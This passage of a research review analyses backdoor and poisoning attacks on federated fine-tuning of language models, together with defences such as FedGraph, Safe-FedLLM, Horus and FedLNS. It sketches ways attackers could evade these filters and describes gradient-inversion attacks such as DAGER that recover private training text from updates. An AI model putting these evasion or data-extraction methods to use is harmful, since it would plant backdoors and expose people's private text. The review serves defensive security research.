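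Chen and colleagues suggest that the defences also fail because of the large number of parameters, since an adapter for Llama has 16.8 million of them. Their results give some reason to doubt this. They compressed the updates with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the updates vary most, and then clustered them. Backdoors still worked 62% of the time on average, against 68% with plain averaging. Ten updates differ from one another in at most nine directions, however many parameters they have, so clustering them never requires a search through 16.8 million dimensions. The new defence in the paper uses cosines between full-length updates, much as FLAME does, but treats very close agreement as suspicious. It caught most of the attackers, so the cosines contained the information needed to detect them, and FLAME failed because it used the wrong rule to interpret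 them.

Two other old defences did no better at producing a safe and useful model. RFA, which approximates the geometric median of the updates, left average attack success at 63%. Clipping combined with strong noise reduced attack success to zero, but the model then produced gibberish.

FLAME reduced average attack success to about 20% on small image classifiers. It did worse on Llama, but model size may not be the reason, because the attacks, the data and the differences between clients also changed, and Chen and colleagues did not test a small model under the same conditions.

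They also varied how much the clients' data differed, but only with plain averaging and their new defence, so it is still an open question whether the old filters get worse on these models as clients become more different. Under plain averaging, backdoors worked 66% of the time when all clients had similar data and 56% when the data differed most. The paper says that differences between clients make the attacks stronger, but its figures contradict this.

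### Training on random words

Attackers who only want to make a model worse can train it on nonsense. In *FedLNS*, Li, Park and colleagues (2026) simulated 200 clients, and the server sampled 20 of them each round. Each malicious client replaced every token the model was supposed to predict with a random one, then trained normally.

The clients trained three language models from scratch, in the style of GPT, BERT and LLaMA, and sent full-model updates. The table gives each model's perplexity with no attackers and when 40% of clients were attackers, in both cases with similar data across clients. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. The three models used different texts, so their perplexities can't be compared with each other.

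| Rule | GPT, 0% | GPT, 40% | BERT, 0% | BERT, 40% | LLaMA, 0% | LLaMA, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 1,243 | 1,591 | 660 | 795 | 213 | 287 |
| Norm clipping | 1,809 | 2,684 | 901 | 1,478 | 243 | 350 |
| Median | 1,485 | 1,751 | 895 | 1,066 | 219 | 255 |
| Trimmed mean | 1,242 | 1,689 | 661 | 1,063 | 213 | 255 |
| Multi-Krum | 1,242 | 1,450 | 661 | 726 | 213 | 229 |
| FLAME | 1,324 | 1,524 | 659 | 819 | 240 | 265 |

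Of the existing defences tested, only Multi-Krum beat plain averaging on all three models under attack. It prevented 79% of the damage on the LLaMA-style model and 41% on the GPT-style model. Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean both had the advantage of using the true share of attackers, which a real server wouldn't know.

When clients had different data, Multi-Krum still prevented 75% of the damage on the LLaMA-style model, but only 4% on the GPT-style one. On the BERT-style model it did worse than plain averaging, with a perplexity of 804 against 732, although those results varied a lot between runs. These results give some support to the prediction that the rules get worse as honest clients differ more. They also suggest that the size of the effect depends heavily on the model and the text.

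Norm clipping did worst because the attack works without large updates. A client that trains normally on random targets sends an update of ordinary size, so clipping slowed the honest clients' progress without reducing the attackers' share of the average. Even without attackers, clipping raised the GPT-style model's perplexity by almost half.

The median also hurt performance when there were no attackers, especially on the BERT-style model, possibly because many words occur in only a few clients' text and a median ignores changes that only a few clients make. The trimmed mean has a milder version of the same problem. With 10% attackers, its perplexity on the BERT-style model was 780, against 693 for plain averaging, so the model did worse with the defence than without it. With 40% attackers, the trimmed mean removes the eight highest and eight lowest of 20 values and averages the remaining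 four.

On the GPT-style model, FLAME's perplexity rose only from 1,324 with no attackers to 1,355 with 30% attackers, then jumped to 1,524 with 40%. Random sampling probably explains the jump. The server samples 20 of the 200 clients each round. At least half of the sampled clients are malicious in about 4% of rounds when 30% of all clients are malicious, and in about 23% of rounds when 40% are. Random sampling also weakens Multi-Krum, because Krum's proof allows at most eight attackers among 20 clients, and at a 40% share the server draws more than eight in about 40% of rounds. Operators therefore need a rule that tolerates a noticeably larger share of attackers in a single round than they expect overall.

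### Do large models resist being ruined?

Ren and colleagues predicted that attackers would rarely ruin a foundation model outright. The experiments by Li and colleagues do not test this prediction, because the attack they used was too mild to ruin a model of any size. With 40% of participants attacking, perplexity under plain averaging rose by only 20% to 35%.

To see why, suppose that federated averaging works roughly like training on everybody's data together. If 40% of the targets are random, the best the model can do is to predict

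q = 0.6p + 0.4u

where p is the prediction it would have learned from clean data and u gives every word the same probability. The model then gives each correct word at least 60% of the probability it would have given it without the attack. Its perplexity on clean text can therefore rise by a factor of at most 1/0.6, or about 1.67. The measured factors lie between 1.20 and 1.35.

This limit depends on the attackers training normally, without scaling up their updates, and not on the number of parameters. A client that scales up its update can still control a plain average, whatever the model's size. The models in *FedLNS* had not been pretrained, so the results can't show whether pretraining makes a model harder to ruin. Testing the prediction would require attackers to send the most damaging updates that a clipping server accepts, on both a small and a large pretrained model.

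### Poison in honest clients' data

Companies and hospitals fine-tune on text from public collections and users, so an attacker can plant examples there and create a backdoor without a malicious client. Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026) tested this route in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*. Every client in their experiments is honest, but some of the training data contains a trigger, either an ordinary word ("Firstly") or a rare string of letters.

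Ten clients with similar data trained adapters for Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B to answer trivia questions. With 10% of the data poisoned and spread over all the clients, the backdoors worked between 93% and 99.5% of the time. The success rate exceeded 70% with 2% of the data poisoned, and levelled off near 95% once about 6% was poisoned. Accuracy on clean questions fell only slightly.

Attack success depends heavily on how many clients hold poisoned data. With the poison ratio fixed at 10%, the success rate was below 1% when one client in ten was affected and above 60% when four in ten were.

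The paper's results are more encouraging than its abstract, which calls existing defences "fundamentally ineffective" against this threat. Krum and FreqFed kept attack success close to zero as long as fewer than half of the clients held poisoned data, though they lowered accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points. FoundationFL, which adds copies of one client's update, did not stop attack success from rising as more clients were affected. All three defences failed once more than half were affected.

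The success of Krum and FreqFed below that point is the clearest evidence here that an old rule can protect a model with 7 billion parameters. FreqFed had failed on another version of Llama-2-7B in the *FedGraph* experiments by Chen and colleagues. Differences in the honest updates are probably the main reason for the different results. Where FreqFed succeeded, the clients had similar data, so their updates were likely to form the dense group that the filter needs. In the *FedGraph* experiments, the honest clients' data differed more and the attackers formed a tighter group.

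The failure above 50% follows from how the rules work. Suppose that every client's data contains the same poison, so that each update is the sum of a clean update Δₖ and a common shift v towards the backdoor. Krum and Multi-Krum compare differences between updates, and the shift cancels:

(Δᵢ + v) − (Δⱼ + v) = Δᵢ − Δⱼ

The rule therefore picks the same clients as it would without the poison, and their updates all contain v. The coordinate median and the trimmed mean also return their usual result plus v. Even FLTrust can't remove the shift by reweighting clients, because every update it could give weight to contains some of it. These rules assume that most clients send clean updates, but honest clients can still send poisoned ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest that clients screen their training data, since no one can inspect individual examples at any other point in the process.

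### When the poison is easiest to find

Zhao and colleagues also tracked how strongly the combined update pointed towards the backdoor during training. They took the difference between the average update of the affected clients and the average update of the clean ones, and scaled it to length 1 to get a direction v̂. They then split the combined update Δ into the part along v̂ and the rest, and calculated

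‖part of Δ along v̂‖² / ‖rest of Δ‖²

This ratio rose quickly in the early rounds, peaked and then declined. Once the model has learned the backdoor, it already gives the attacker's answer to poisoned examples, so these examples produce almost no gradient. The affected clients' updates then look much like everyone else's, even though the backdoor is still in the model. (A real server couldn't calculate the ratio because it doesn't know which clients are affected.)

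If the same happens with safety poisoning, it could help explain why Ye and colleagues found no difference between malicious and honest updates. They compared updates from the last of 100 rounds, when the model had probably learned most of what the attackers were teaching it. Tao and colleagues' classifier also became less precise in later rounds, though they attribute this to changes in all clients' updates as the model develops. A fair test of whether a server can tell malicious clients from honest ones would also compare updates from the first rounds.

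A filter that works only early in training doesn't help if the model was poisoned before training began. The four fine-tuning studies start from published models that are assumed to be clean, and Li and colleagues train theirs from scratch. None of these studies therefore tests the last of the ten predictions, which concerns whether a backdoor in the pretrained model would survive fine-tuning by honest clients.

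## Trials of defences designed for federated language models

The old filters reject updates that lie far from the rest, which on language models often led them to keep the attackers' updates. Several newer defences are built around a small part of the update, or a relation between updates, in which attackers and honest clients differ. In their designers' own tests, these filters usually beat the old ones, often by a wide margin. Their main weakness is that the server typically inspects only a small part of each update but then averages all of it. The tests provide little evidence of what an attacker who knows this could do.

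### A classifier trained on simulated attacks

Safe-FedLLM has some of the largest reported gains. Tao and colleagues built it on their finding that malicious and honest changes to the adapter matrix B form separate groups. It works as follows:

1. Before the real training starts, the server simulates it with half of the clients malicious and records their adapters over the first ten rounds. The server runs the simulation itself, so it knows which clients are malicious.
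2. For each recorded adapter, it takes the change in the B matrices of the model's first layer, writes the numbers as one long vector and scales this to length 1. Call the result x.
3. It fits a linear classifier, s = σ(a·x + c), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The fit picks a and c so that s is close to 1 for malicious updates and close to 0 for honest ones.
4. During the real training, clients with high scores get less weight in the average. If the average weight in a round falls below 0.2, the server skips the round.

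Because x has length 1, a·x is proportional to the cosine of the angle between the update and a. FLTrust had already scored clients by a cosine, but its reference direction comes from clean data, while a points towards a known attack.

The paper tests three ways of turning scores into weights. The step-level variant scores the adapter after each of a client's ten local training steps and counts how many steps look honest. The client-level variant scores only the final update. In the shadow-level variant, each client trains a second adapter that is used only for inspection and never enters the shared model. If the classifier flags one of a client's ten steps, the client loses about half its weight, and if it flags five, the client keeps less than 1% of it.

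The table shows safety scores when three of the ten clients were malicious and trained on BeaverTails. The old rules did very badly in this same set-up.

| Rule | Llama, LMSYS-Chat | Llama, WildChat | Qwen, LMSYS-Chat | Qwen, WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging, no attack | 90.8 | 84.8 | 97.7 | 97.3 |
| Best existing rule | 61.7 | 51.5 | 80.6 | 76.5 |
| Step-level | 88.9 | 80.6 | 70.4 | 83.7 |
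| Client-level | 84.4 | 82.1 | 69.0 | 83.9 |
| Shadow-level | 91.9 | 79.4 | 97.9 | 97.5 |

On Llama, all three variants recovered most of the lost safety. On Qwen with LMSYS-Chat, only the shadow-level variant did, and four existing rules, including Multi-Krum and FLAME, beat the other two. So the classifier works better on some models than others, even though Tao and colleagues train a new one for each.

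The defence does not need an honest majority. The shadow-level variant still scored 94.0 on Llama with LMSYS-Chat when five of the ten clients were malicious. In that setting, attackers outnumber honest clients in half of the rounds when the server samples three clients. The classifier assesses each update separately, so one honest client in a round can be enough.

The client-level variant is more lenient than it looks. By the paper's formula, an update with the maximum score of 1 still keeps a weight of 0.13. If the other two clients in the round score near zero, the attacker's share of the average falls from 33% to about 6%, but not to nothing. This may be one reason why the variant scored lowest on Llama with LMSYS-Chat, even though it flagged every malicious update there. It also flagged 7.5% of the honest ones. (The percentages fit a count of only 60 updates, so they are rough.)

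Training took 2 hours 40 minutes with any variant, compared with 2 hours 35 minutes with plain averaging, but the shadow-level variant doubled graphics memory use from 20.6 to 41.2 gigabytes. An adapter is far too small to explain this increase, so a second copy of the language model probably runs alongside the first. A hospital with one 24-gigabyte card could take part in ordinary training but couldn't run the shadow-level variant.

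The need for labelled examples is a greater limitation. The server must know what kind of attack to expect, and Tao and colleagues trained the classifier on other examples from the same datasets that the attackers and honest clients used. They did not test it on an attack from an unfamiliar source. The defence also requires all clients to start from the same random adapter as the simulation, and Tao and colleagues admit this may be hard to guarantee in practice.

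### Removing clients by their place in a graph

Chen and colleagues avoid labelled attacks. Their defence, FedGraph, uses the finding that attackers who train towards the same backdoor often send unusually similar updates. In each round, the server takes three steps:

1. It calculates the cosine between every pair of updates and links two clients if the cosine is above 0.8.
2. It describes each client with three numbers: how many links it has, how often it lies on the shortest path between two other clients (betweenness), and how close it is to all the others in the graph (closeness).
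3. It runs HDBSCAN on these descriptions, looks for a group that contains more than half of the clients, and gives everyone outside it zero weight.

The cosines and HDBSCAN in FedGraph both come from FLAME. FLAME relies on honest clients sending similar updates, while FedGraph relies on them having similar positions in the graph.

In two rounds reported in the paper, each of the four attackers was linked to the other three and to no one else. In one round, the six honest updates were so scattered that none of the honest clients had a link. Their descriptions were all (0, 0, 0), so HDBSCAN treated them as identical and kept them. In the other round, every honest client was linked to the other five, and the six again formed the largest group. The honest clients agreed more than the attackers did in that round, so FedGraph does not simply remove clients for agreeing.

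Cases where only some honest clients have links to one another look harder. If three honest clients were linked and three had no links, the four attackers would be the largest group sharing a position. The paper does not discuss such a case, but it probably occurs in some rounds, because detection got worse when clients' data differed most. The filter then caught 85% of malicious updates on average and only 56% of those with the Sleeper backdoor, compared with 98% of malicious updates when the data differed only mildly. Even so, backdoors rarely worked in any of these tests.

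In the main test on Llama, where attackers tried to make the model give insulting answers, FedGraph removed 95.5% of malicious updates and 2.3% of honest ones. None of the five backdoors worked afterwards. In other Llama tests, Sleeper still made the model comply with 21% of harmful requests, and VPI made it refuse 18% of harmless ones. These results contradict the claim in Chen and colleagues' abstract that the defence consistently keeps attack success below 10%.

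The highest figures, around 40%, are for attacks that make the model misjudge the sentiment of a sentence. They say less about the defence than they seem to. Averaged over three models and five backdoors, the model gave the attacker's label this often:

| Rule | Without trigger | With trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 40% | 67% |
| FedGraph | 40% | 41% |

With FedGraph, the trigger made almost no difference, so the backdoor was nearly gone. The remaining 40% could be ordinary mistakes or sentences for which the attacker's label happens to be correct.

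The evidence that FedGraph keeps the model useful is weaker. Chen and colleagues report a perplexity of 353 with FedGraph and more than 255,000 with plain averaging. Picking words at random from the whole vocabulary would give a lower perplexity than plain averaging did, so something other than the backdoor must have gone wrong in the model or the measurement.

The results also leave it unclear which of the three numbers matters. Removing betweenness hurt detection most in the tests, yet betweenness was zero for all ten clients in both example rounds. Betweenness may help in other rounds, or the differences in detection may be noise.

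With 50 clients, FedGraph raised the time per round by about 20% when clients took only two training steps with small batches. Comparing the updates takes the same time however long the clients train, so with the 15 steps used in the main experiments, the extra time would be about 3%. This differs from the paper's prediction that the percentage would stay similar with longer training.

FedGraph needs an honest majority. It also needs more than one attacker, because it relies on agreement between attackers. When one of ten clients was malicious, FedGraph caught it in 30% to 40% of rounds. A lone attacker did little damage even under plain averaging, where its backdoor worked 10% of the time on average. With three attackers, FedGraph caught only 17% of Sleeper's malicious updates, and the backdoor worked 34% of the time, about as often as with no defence.

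The attacks behind these figures had unstable success rates. Under plain averaging, the VPI backdoor worked 36% of the time with two attackers, 4% with three and 81% with four. More attackers should not make a backdoor weaker, so a difference between two single runs is poor evidence for or against a defence.

### Should the server inspect A or B?

Tao and colleagues use B to detect attackers. Horus, the defence that Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) propose in *Heterogeneity-Oblivious Robust Federated Learning*, uses A instead, because they found A much steadier than B across clients and rounds.

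Horus is for clients whose models have different architectures. Each client adds rank-8 adapters to the first and final layers of its own model and sends only those. The server then calculates the singular values of each client's A matrix, which measure how strongly the matrix acts in each of its main directions. It summarises them with two numbers, the five largest values' share of the total and the entropy, which is high when the values are nearly equal. The client whose numbers differ most from the round's average gets the highest suspicion score. After removing suspects, the server weights the remaining adapters by how well their main direction agrees with that of the previous global adapter, a method similar to FLTrust's weighting.

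The server removes clients whose score is above the 95th percentile. With ten clients, only the highest score can be above it. The tests had two attackers per round, so at this threshold at least one always remained, and the weighting had to limit its influence. In a round without attackers, the server would remove an honest client.

Horus still had the best accuracy in 49 of 54 combinations of dataset, attack and data split. Its average lead over the strongest competitor was only 2.7 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 3.3 on CIFAR-100. Which matrix the server inspected made a bigger difference. Under one attack on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 48.4% when the server inspected A, 37.6% when it inspected B, and 39.8% when it inspected both.

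The two findings would conflict if both defences used the matrices in the same way, but they don't. Let G be the gradient of the error with respect to the product BA. The gradients for the two matrices are then

∇_B = G Aᵀ and ∇_A = Bᵀ G

B is zero at the start of training, so ∇_A is zero too and only B changes at first, whether the client is honest or malicious. B therefore contains most of the information about what a client has taught the model, but also most of the variation between honest clients.

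Which matrix is better to inspect depends on whether the defence has labelled examples of attacks. Safe-FedLLM's classifier is trained on such examples, so it can pick out one direction in B and ignore honest variation in all the others. It also does most of its filtering early in training, when B changes most. Horus has no labels and flags any unusual client, so honest variation can cause false alarms and a steadier matrix helps. Horus also uses only singular values, which omit the direction of a change, and direction is all that the classifier uses.

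This explanation is plausible but untested, because neither paper tries both matrices with both kinds of detector on a language model. Horus was tested on small convolutional and recurrent image classifiers, so its choice of A may not carry over to language models at all. In one common set-up, clients freeze A, as in FFA-LoRA. Every client then has the same A, so the server gains no information by inspecting it.

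Horus provides some evidence that training fewer parameters can help a defender. Under the same attack, averaging all the parameters of two layers gave 12.9 percentage points more accuracy than averaging all layers, and using adapters in those two layers raised accuracy further. Accuracy was highest at adapter rank 16 and fell by one to two points at ranks 32 and 64. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the extra room that a larger update gives attackers. But their clients had different architectures, which makes full-model averaging a poor choice even without an attack, so not all of the 12.9-point gain comes from better security.

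### Screening by normalisation layers

Language models contain normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers that pass between the larger layers. They have few parameters, and every part of the model depends on them. Li and colleagues use changes in these parameters as a short signature of each client's update in their defence, FedLNS:

1. The server extracts the signature from the full update, so clients send nothing extra.
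2. It stores the latest signature of every client it has seen. The shared model stays unchanged until the store covers 100 of the 200 clients, which takes about seven rounds with 20 clients per round.
3. For each parameter, it calculates the median over all stored signatures and the typical distance from that median. A client's deviation is how far its signature lies from the median, in units of that typical distance, for a middling parameter.
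4. It checks whether one or two bell-shaped clusters describe the current round's signatures better, with a penalty for using two. If two fit better, it keeps the clients in the cluster with the smaller deviation.
5. It averages the full updates of the clients it has kept.

The median and the clustering are familiar techniques. The more important addition is the store of past signatures, which reduces the effect of unlucky sampling. Attackers who make up 40% of all clients are sometimes a majority of the 20 clients in a round, but the chance that they make up more than half of 100 randomly drawn clients in the store is about 0.1%. The server can therefore keep the honest cluster even in a round where it is the smaller one.

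In the experiments with random target words described earlier, FedLNS beat all six existing rules when 40% of clients were malicious. The table shows how much of the attack's damage to perplexity each rule prevented when clients had similar data.

| Model | Multi-Krum | FedLNS |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-style | 41% | 89% |
| BERT-style | 51% | 72% |
| LLaMA-style | 79% | 94% |

The advantage was larger when clients had different data, especially on the GPT-style model. Perplexity there was 1,287 with FedLNS and 1,580 with the best existing rule. Without attackers, the defence raised that model's perplexity by about 0.3% over plain averaging. These are good results, but the attack was mild, and the attackers did not adapt it to any of the defences.

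FedLNS needs no labelled attacks and no estimate of the share of clients that are attackers. It needs an honest majority in the client population and stable client identities, because an attacker who could register many times could fill the store.

A bigger obstacle for current practice is that LoRA normally freezes the normalisation layers, which would leave the signature empty. The clients in these experiments instead trained whole models from scratch. Clients using LoRA could also train the normalisation parameters, which for LLaMA-7B would add about 266,000 parameters to a rank-32 adapter of 16.8 million, or 1.6%. The experiments do not show whether the signature would still reveal attackers when clients fine-tune a pretrained model.

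### Defences for narrower cases

Some federations freeze the whole pretrained model and train only a small classifier on top, known as a task head. *FedRACE* (Yan, Yang and Du, 2025) presents a defence for this case. A small network turns the frozen model's features into a compact form in which a linear rule can separate the classes. The server then fits a statistical model to each client's predictions for each class and measures how badly the predictions fit it. The server sets the threshold for suspecting a client from a theoretical bound on classification errors, and repeats the decision in randomised votes so that one unlucky decision matters less.

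FedRACE caught up to 99.3% of malicious clients and wrongly flagged fewer than 1.2% of honest ones. But the tests used image datasets, and the method relies on a fixed list of classes. It could suit a model that sorts hospital notes by urgency, but not a chat model, which has no such list. The paper's abstract mentions diverse attacks but no adaptive one.

Filters on updates fail when most honest clients hold the same poisoned text. ProtegoFed addresses this by filtering poisoned samples at the clients. This requires the clients' cooperation, which is reasonable to expect from a company that has collected bad data by accident, but a malicious client can leave the filter off. Federations worried about both accidental poisoning and malicious clients would have to combine a filter at the clients with one at the server.

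TinyGuard's designers present it as suited to foundation models because it avoids computationally heavy comparisons between long updates, but they have not yet tested it on one. For adapters, the earlier calculations suggest that those comparisons take little computation anyway. The more important test would be whether TinyGuard can still distinguish honest clients from attackers when both are fine-tuning a language model.

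### What an attacker who knows the defence could do

Chen and colleagues discuss adaptive attacks on FedGraph but don't build one. They argue that using fewer attackers or less poisoned data makes detection harder but also weakens the backdoor. Their results partly support this. When attackers poisoned only 20% of their data, the filter still removed 80% to 93% of their updates.

The paper also reports that doubling the length of malicious updates made the model collapse into repeating "2024 2024", which it counts as a failed backdoor. This would be a success for an attacker who wants to ruin the model, and it is evidence against the prediction that clients can rarely ruin a foundation model.

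The trade-off leaves out an easier option. FedGraph links clients whose updates have a cosine above 0.8. Suppose that all attackers start from the same malicious update, of length 1, and each adds its own random vector of length z. In millions of dimensions, random vectors are almost at right angles, so the cosine between two attackers becomes

1 / (1 + z²)

This falls below 0.8 once z is larger than 0.5. The attackers then have no links and look exactly like scattered honest clients, while their updates are only about 12% longer than before. When the server averages four of these updates, the random parts largely cancel and the malicious part remains. The trick would fail in rounds where all honest clients are linked, because the attackers would be the only clients without links. An experiment is needed to show how often the trick succeeds and whether the backdoor survives the noise.

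Safe-FedLLM has simpler gaps. The step-level and client-level variants stop updating the clients' weights after round 20 of 100, because the classifier becomes less precise. A client could train honestly for 20 rounds and then attack for the remaining 80 with its full weight. The shadow-level variant keeps checking after round 20, but it inspects an adapter that the client trains separately. The method doesn't force clients to use the same data for both adapters, so a malicious client could train the inspected one on harmless conversations and the real one on harmful ones. Tao and colleagues report no test of either attack.

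Li and colleagues explicitly exclude attackers who imitate honest signatures. Such an attacker could train once on clean text and once on poisoned text, then send the normalisation parameters from the clean run with everything else from the poisoned one. Against Horus, an attacker could keep an honest A and put the whole attack into B, which FFA-LoRA shows is enough to teach a model something new. Horus would still compare the main direction of B with the previous global one, so the attack might only partly succeed. Zhang and colleagues do test an attack tailored to the aggregation rule, and Horus beat the other defences against it on all three datasets. They don't explain how they tailored it to Horus, so it is unclear whether it used this strategy.

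The server could close some of these gaps by inspecting everything it averages. Safe-FedLLM's classifier uses about 41,000 of the 3.4 million numbers in a Llama adapter, all from the first of 32 layers. These figures assume adapters on two attention matrices per layer, which matches the paper's parameter count. One classifier per layer would need about 1.3 million weights in total, which is still small. But each classifier checks only one direction, a. An attacker who runs a similar simulation on public data can estimate that direction and remove it from the update, leaving the rest of the attack in place. The server would have to keep its simulation data secret or retrain the classifiers on attack updates with that direction removed.

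## Experiments that recover private text from updates

A server that can inspect every update for poison can also try to recover the text the update was computed from. Ren and colleagues expected that reconstructing data from a foundation model's updates would be feasible but take substantial resources. Since 2024, attackers have recovered whole batches of text from models with billions of parameters, using fewer resources than Ren and colleagues expected. Large models can leak more text per update than small ones. The main obstacles for an attacker are a large amount of text in each update and, probably, low-rank adapters.

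### Why gradient matching worked better on images

In the first gradient inversion attacks, the attacker filled a dummy batch with random values, computed its gradient, and repeatedly adjusted the values to bring that gradient closer to the one the client sent. This works well for images because a pixel can change by a small amount, and the attacker can measure whether the change helped.

An attacker can't change words by small amounts but can adjust their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. The result usually lies between real tokens, so the attacker has to round it to the nearest one. *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (Feng, Chegne and colleagues, 2024) describes two further problems. A token's position affects the model's input much less than the token's identity does, so attacks often find the right words in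 the wrong order. Clients also tend to train with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each step, so even the correct text doesn't reproduce the client's gradient exactly.

Petrov, Dimitrov and colleagues (2024), in *DAGER*, measured how poorly two early attacks recovered text. They used ROUGE-1, which scores the overlap in single words from 0 to 100, and ROUGE-2, which does the same for pairs of neighbouring words. For single sentences on the language model BERT, TAG scored 78.9 on ROUGE-1 but only 10.3 on ROUGE-2, so it found most of the words but little of their order. LAMP, which uses a second language model to improve the order, scored 73.3 on ROUGE-1 for single sentences on GPT-2. With eight sentences per batch, that score fell to 8.9.

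GRAB, an attack by Feng and colleagues, alternates gradient matching with a search for a better word order, and also estimates which parts of the network dropout switched off. They tested it mainly on a version of BERT with 110 million parameters and on texts of about 3 to 27 words. With dropout off and trainable embeddings, GRAB recovered up to 92.9% of the text. In a more realistic setting, with dropout on and frozen embeddings, its recovery rate was up to 48.5% higher than the best earlier attack's. For the sentence "was the child running to the car?", it returned "was running to the car the child?"

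By default, GRAB runs 10,000 steps of gradient matching, and each step computes gradients through the model. This takes a lot of computation for a model with 7 billion parameters, so the belief that a model's size protects clients was reasonable as long as attackers had to use gradient matching.

### What a linear layer's gradient reveals

The newer attacks avoid much of this search by using a simple fact about linear layers. If the tokens in a batch enter a layer as vectors x₁, …, x_b, the gradient for the layer's weights is

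∇W = Σₜ δₜ xₜᵀ

where δₜ is the error signal that training sends back for token t. Every row of the gradient is therefore a weighted sum of the inputs.

Take a layer with three dimensions and a batch of two tokens, whose embeddings are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). The client might send a gradient with the rows

(1, 3, 4), (2, 1, 3) and (1, 1, 2).

The first row is the first embedding plus three times the second, but the server isn't given that formula. In every row, though, the third number is the sum of the other two. All the rows therefore lie in one plane, and so must the embeddings that produced them. The server can test each embedding in the vocabulary by checking whether it follows the same rule. The embeddings (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) pass, while (1, 1, 0) fails because 1 + 1 is not 0.

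If a third token lay outside this plane, the rows would normally span all three dimensions and every candidate would pass. The check therefore works only if the batch has fewer tokens than the layer has dimensions. It also requires that no token's error signal be a combination of the others, which Petrov and colleagues say holds in practice.

In three dimensions, a wrong token could easily lie in the plane by chance, but in a layer with 4,096 dimensions this almost never happens if the batch is small enough. Because computers round numbers, the attacker has to accept candidates that lie very close to the span, the set of all weighted sums of the rows. If the client adds noise, it becomes difficult to choose how close a candidate must be.

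### Whole batches from a model with 7 billion parameters

DAGER applies this check twice. It first uses the gradient of the first attention layer to find which tokens the client used. It then uses the gradient of the second attention layer, whose inputs depend on the surrounding words, to find how the tokens fit together. In GPT-style models each position depends only on earlier tokens, so the attacker can rebuild a sentence one token at a time.

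In one test on GPT-2, the batch contained 32 sentences with 391 tokens in total. The first check reduced about 50,000 possible opening tokens to fewer than 300, and the second left exactly the 32 correct ones. The attacker only has to run candidates through the model's first block, so adding more blocks creates almost no extra work.

The table shows ROUGE-1 for batches of 16 to 128 sentences. CoLA contains short example sentences from linguistics, and Rotten Tomatoes contains longer sentences from film reviews.

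| Model and data | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, CoLA | 100 | 100 | 100 | 30.3 |
| LLaMA-2 7B, CoLA | 100 | 100 | 99.9 | 99.5 |
| GPT-2, Rotten Tomatoes | 100 | 98.0 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| LLaMA-2 7B, Rotten Tomatoes | 100 | 100 | 97.9 | 99.7 |

GPT-2's layers have 768 dimensions and LLaMA-2's have 4,096. GPT-2 stopped leaking whole sentences once the batch contained too many tokens, which happened at smaller batch sizes when the sentences were longer. The two models differ in more than width, but a comparison within the GPT-2 family also suggests that wider models leak more. With 64 film-review sentences, ROUGE-1 was 2.8 on the base model and 44.1 on a larger, wider version.

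The attack on LLaMA-2 took more than two hours for a batch of 128. That would be slow for an attacker targeting the messages of a million phone users, but it would be little obstacle to one targeting the notes of ten hospitals.

DAGER does much worse on encoders such as BERT. Every position in an encoder depends on the whole sentence, so the attacker has to test complete sentences, and the number of combinations grows quickly. With eight film-review sentences on BERT, ROUGE-1 was only 37.1.

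A client's text can remain recoverable after several rounds of local training. Petrov and colleagues let a client train GPT-2 on 16 sentences in mini-batches of four and gave the attacker only the final update. The recovered text had a ROUGE-1 score of 95.4 after ten passes over the data and 96.0 after 20. Repeated passes send the same tokens into the first layer, so they add little to the span of that layer's inputs. They do change the inputs to the second layer, because the first block changes during training. A higher learning rate makes this change larger, and raising it fivefold lowered the score to 84.2.

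### Longer texts and noisy gradients

Film-review sentences are much shorter than clinical notes. Li and Li (2026), in *SOMP*, attacked batches of whole film reviews of up to 512 tokens. Their attack first generates many candidate texts that fit the gradient's structure. It then calculates the gradient each candidate would produce, and picks a small set of candidates whose gradients, when weighted and summed, come closest to the client's gradient. Removing this last step reduced the attack's performance more than removing any other part.

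With 16 reviews per batch on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, SOMP scored 76.4 and DAGER scored 31.6. The paper labels these scores ROUGE-L, which measures the longest matching sequence of words, but some values in the same table appear elsewhere as ROUGE-2. On Qwen3-8B with the same batch size, SOMP scored 83.5 on English reviews and 72.8 on French ones.

SOMP's lead over DAGER may be exaggerated. Four reviews of at most 512 tokens each contain at most 2,048 tokens, half the width of GPT-J, so DAGER should have recovered them almost perfectly, but it scored 58.4. It scored 71.6 on GPT-2, where four reviews probably contain more tokens than the model's width of 768. According to the span argument, DAGER should have scored higher on GPT-J. Li and Li re-implemented DAGER for their comparison, so their version may have performed worse than the original.

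A small amount of noise can make DAGER reject the correct candidate, because it accepts only candidates whose distance from the span is below a threshold. TIGER (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) instead minimises that distance. It starts from random embeddings, moves them closer to the span, and converts them to tokens at the end.

Kalikman and colleagues tested TIGER on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a model with 4 billion parameters, using passages of up to 256 tokens. When they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.001 to the gradient, TIGER's ROUGE-1 score stayed above 70, while DAGER's fell to almost zero. These scores can't be compared with SOMP's 26.7 on GPT-2 with noise of 0.0001, because the effect of noise depends on the size of the gradient. Adding noise doesn't by itself guarantee differential privacy.

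TIGER also improves results on encoders. On EmbeddingGemma, which has 300 million parameters, it reached a ROUGE-1 of 60 with batches of up to 16 passages. Because the attacker optimises all the passages together, several can end up identical. TIGER prevents this by also requiring the recovered embeddings to cover the whole span of the gradient.

This robustness takes a lot of computation. With its default settings on Gemma, the attack tries 500 starting points for each token and adjusts each one 3,000 times, for a total of 1.5 million adjustments per token. It also assumes that the server knows how many passages are in the batch and how long each one is.

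### One client reading the others' text

A curious client can remove its own contribution from the combined update, but it still has to separate the other clients' text. Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues showed in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients During Federated Learning* (2026) that this is sometimes possible. Their attack never needs an individual update, so secure aggregation wouldn't stop it.

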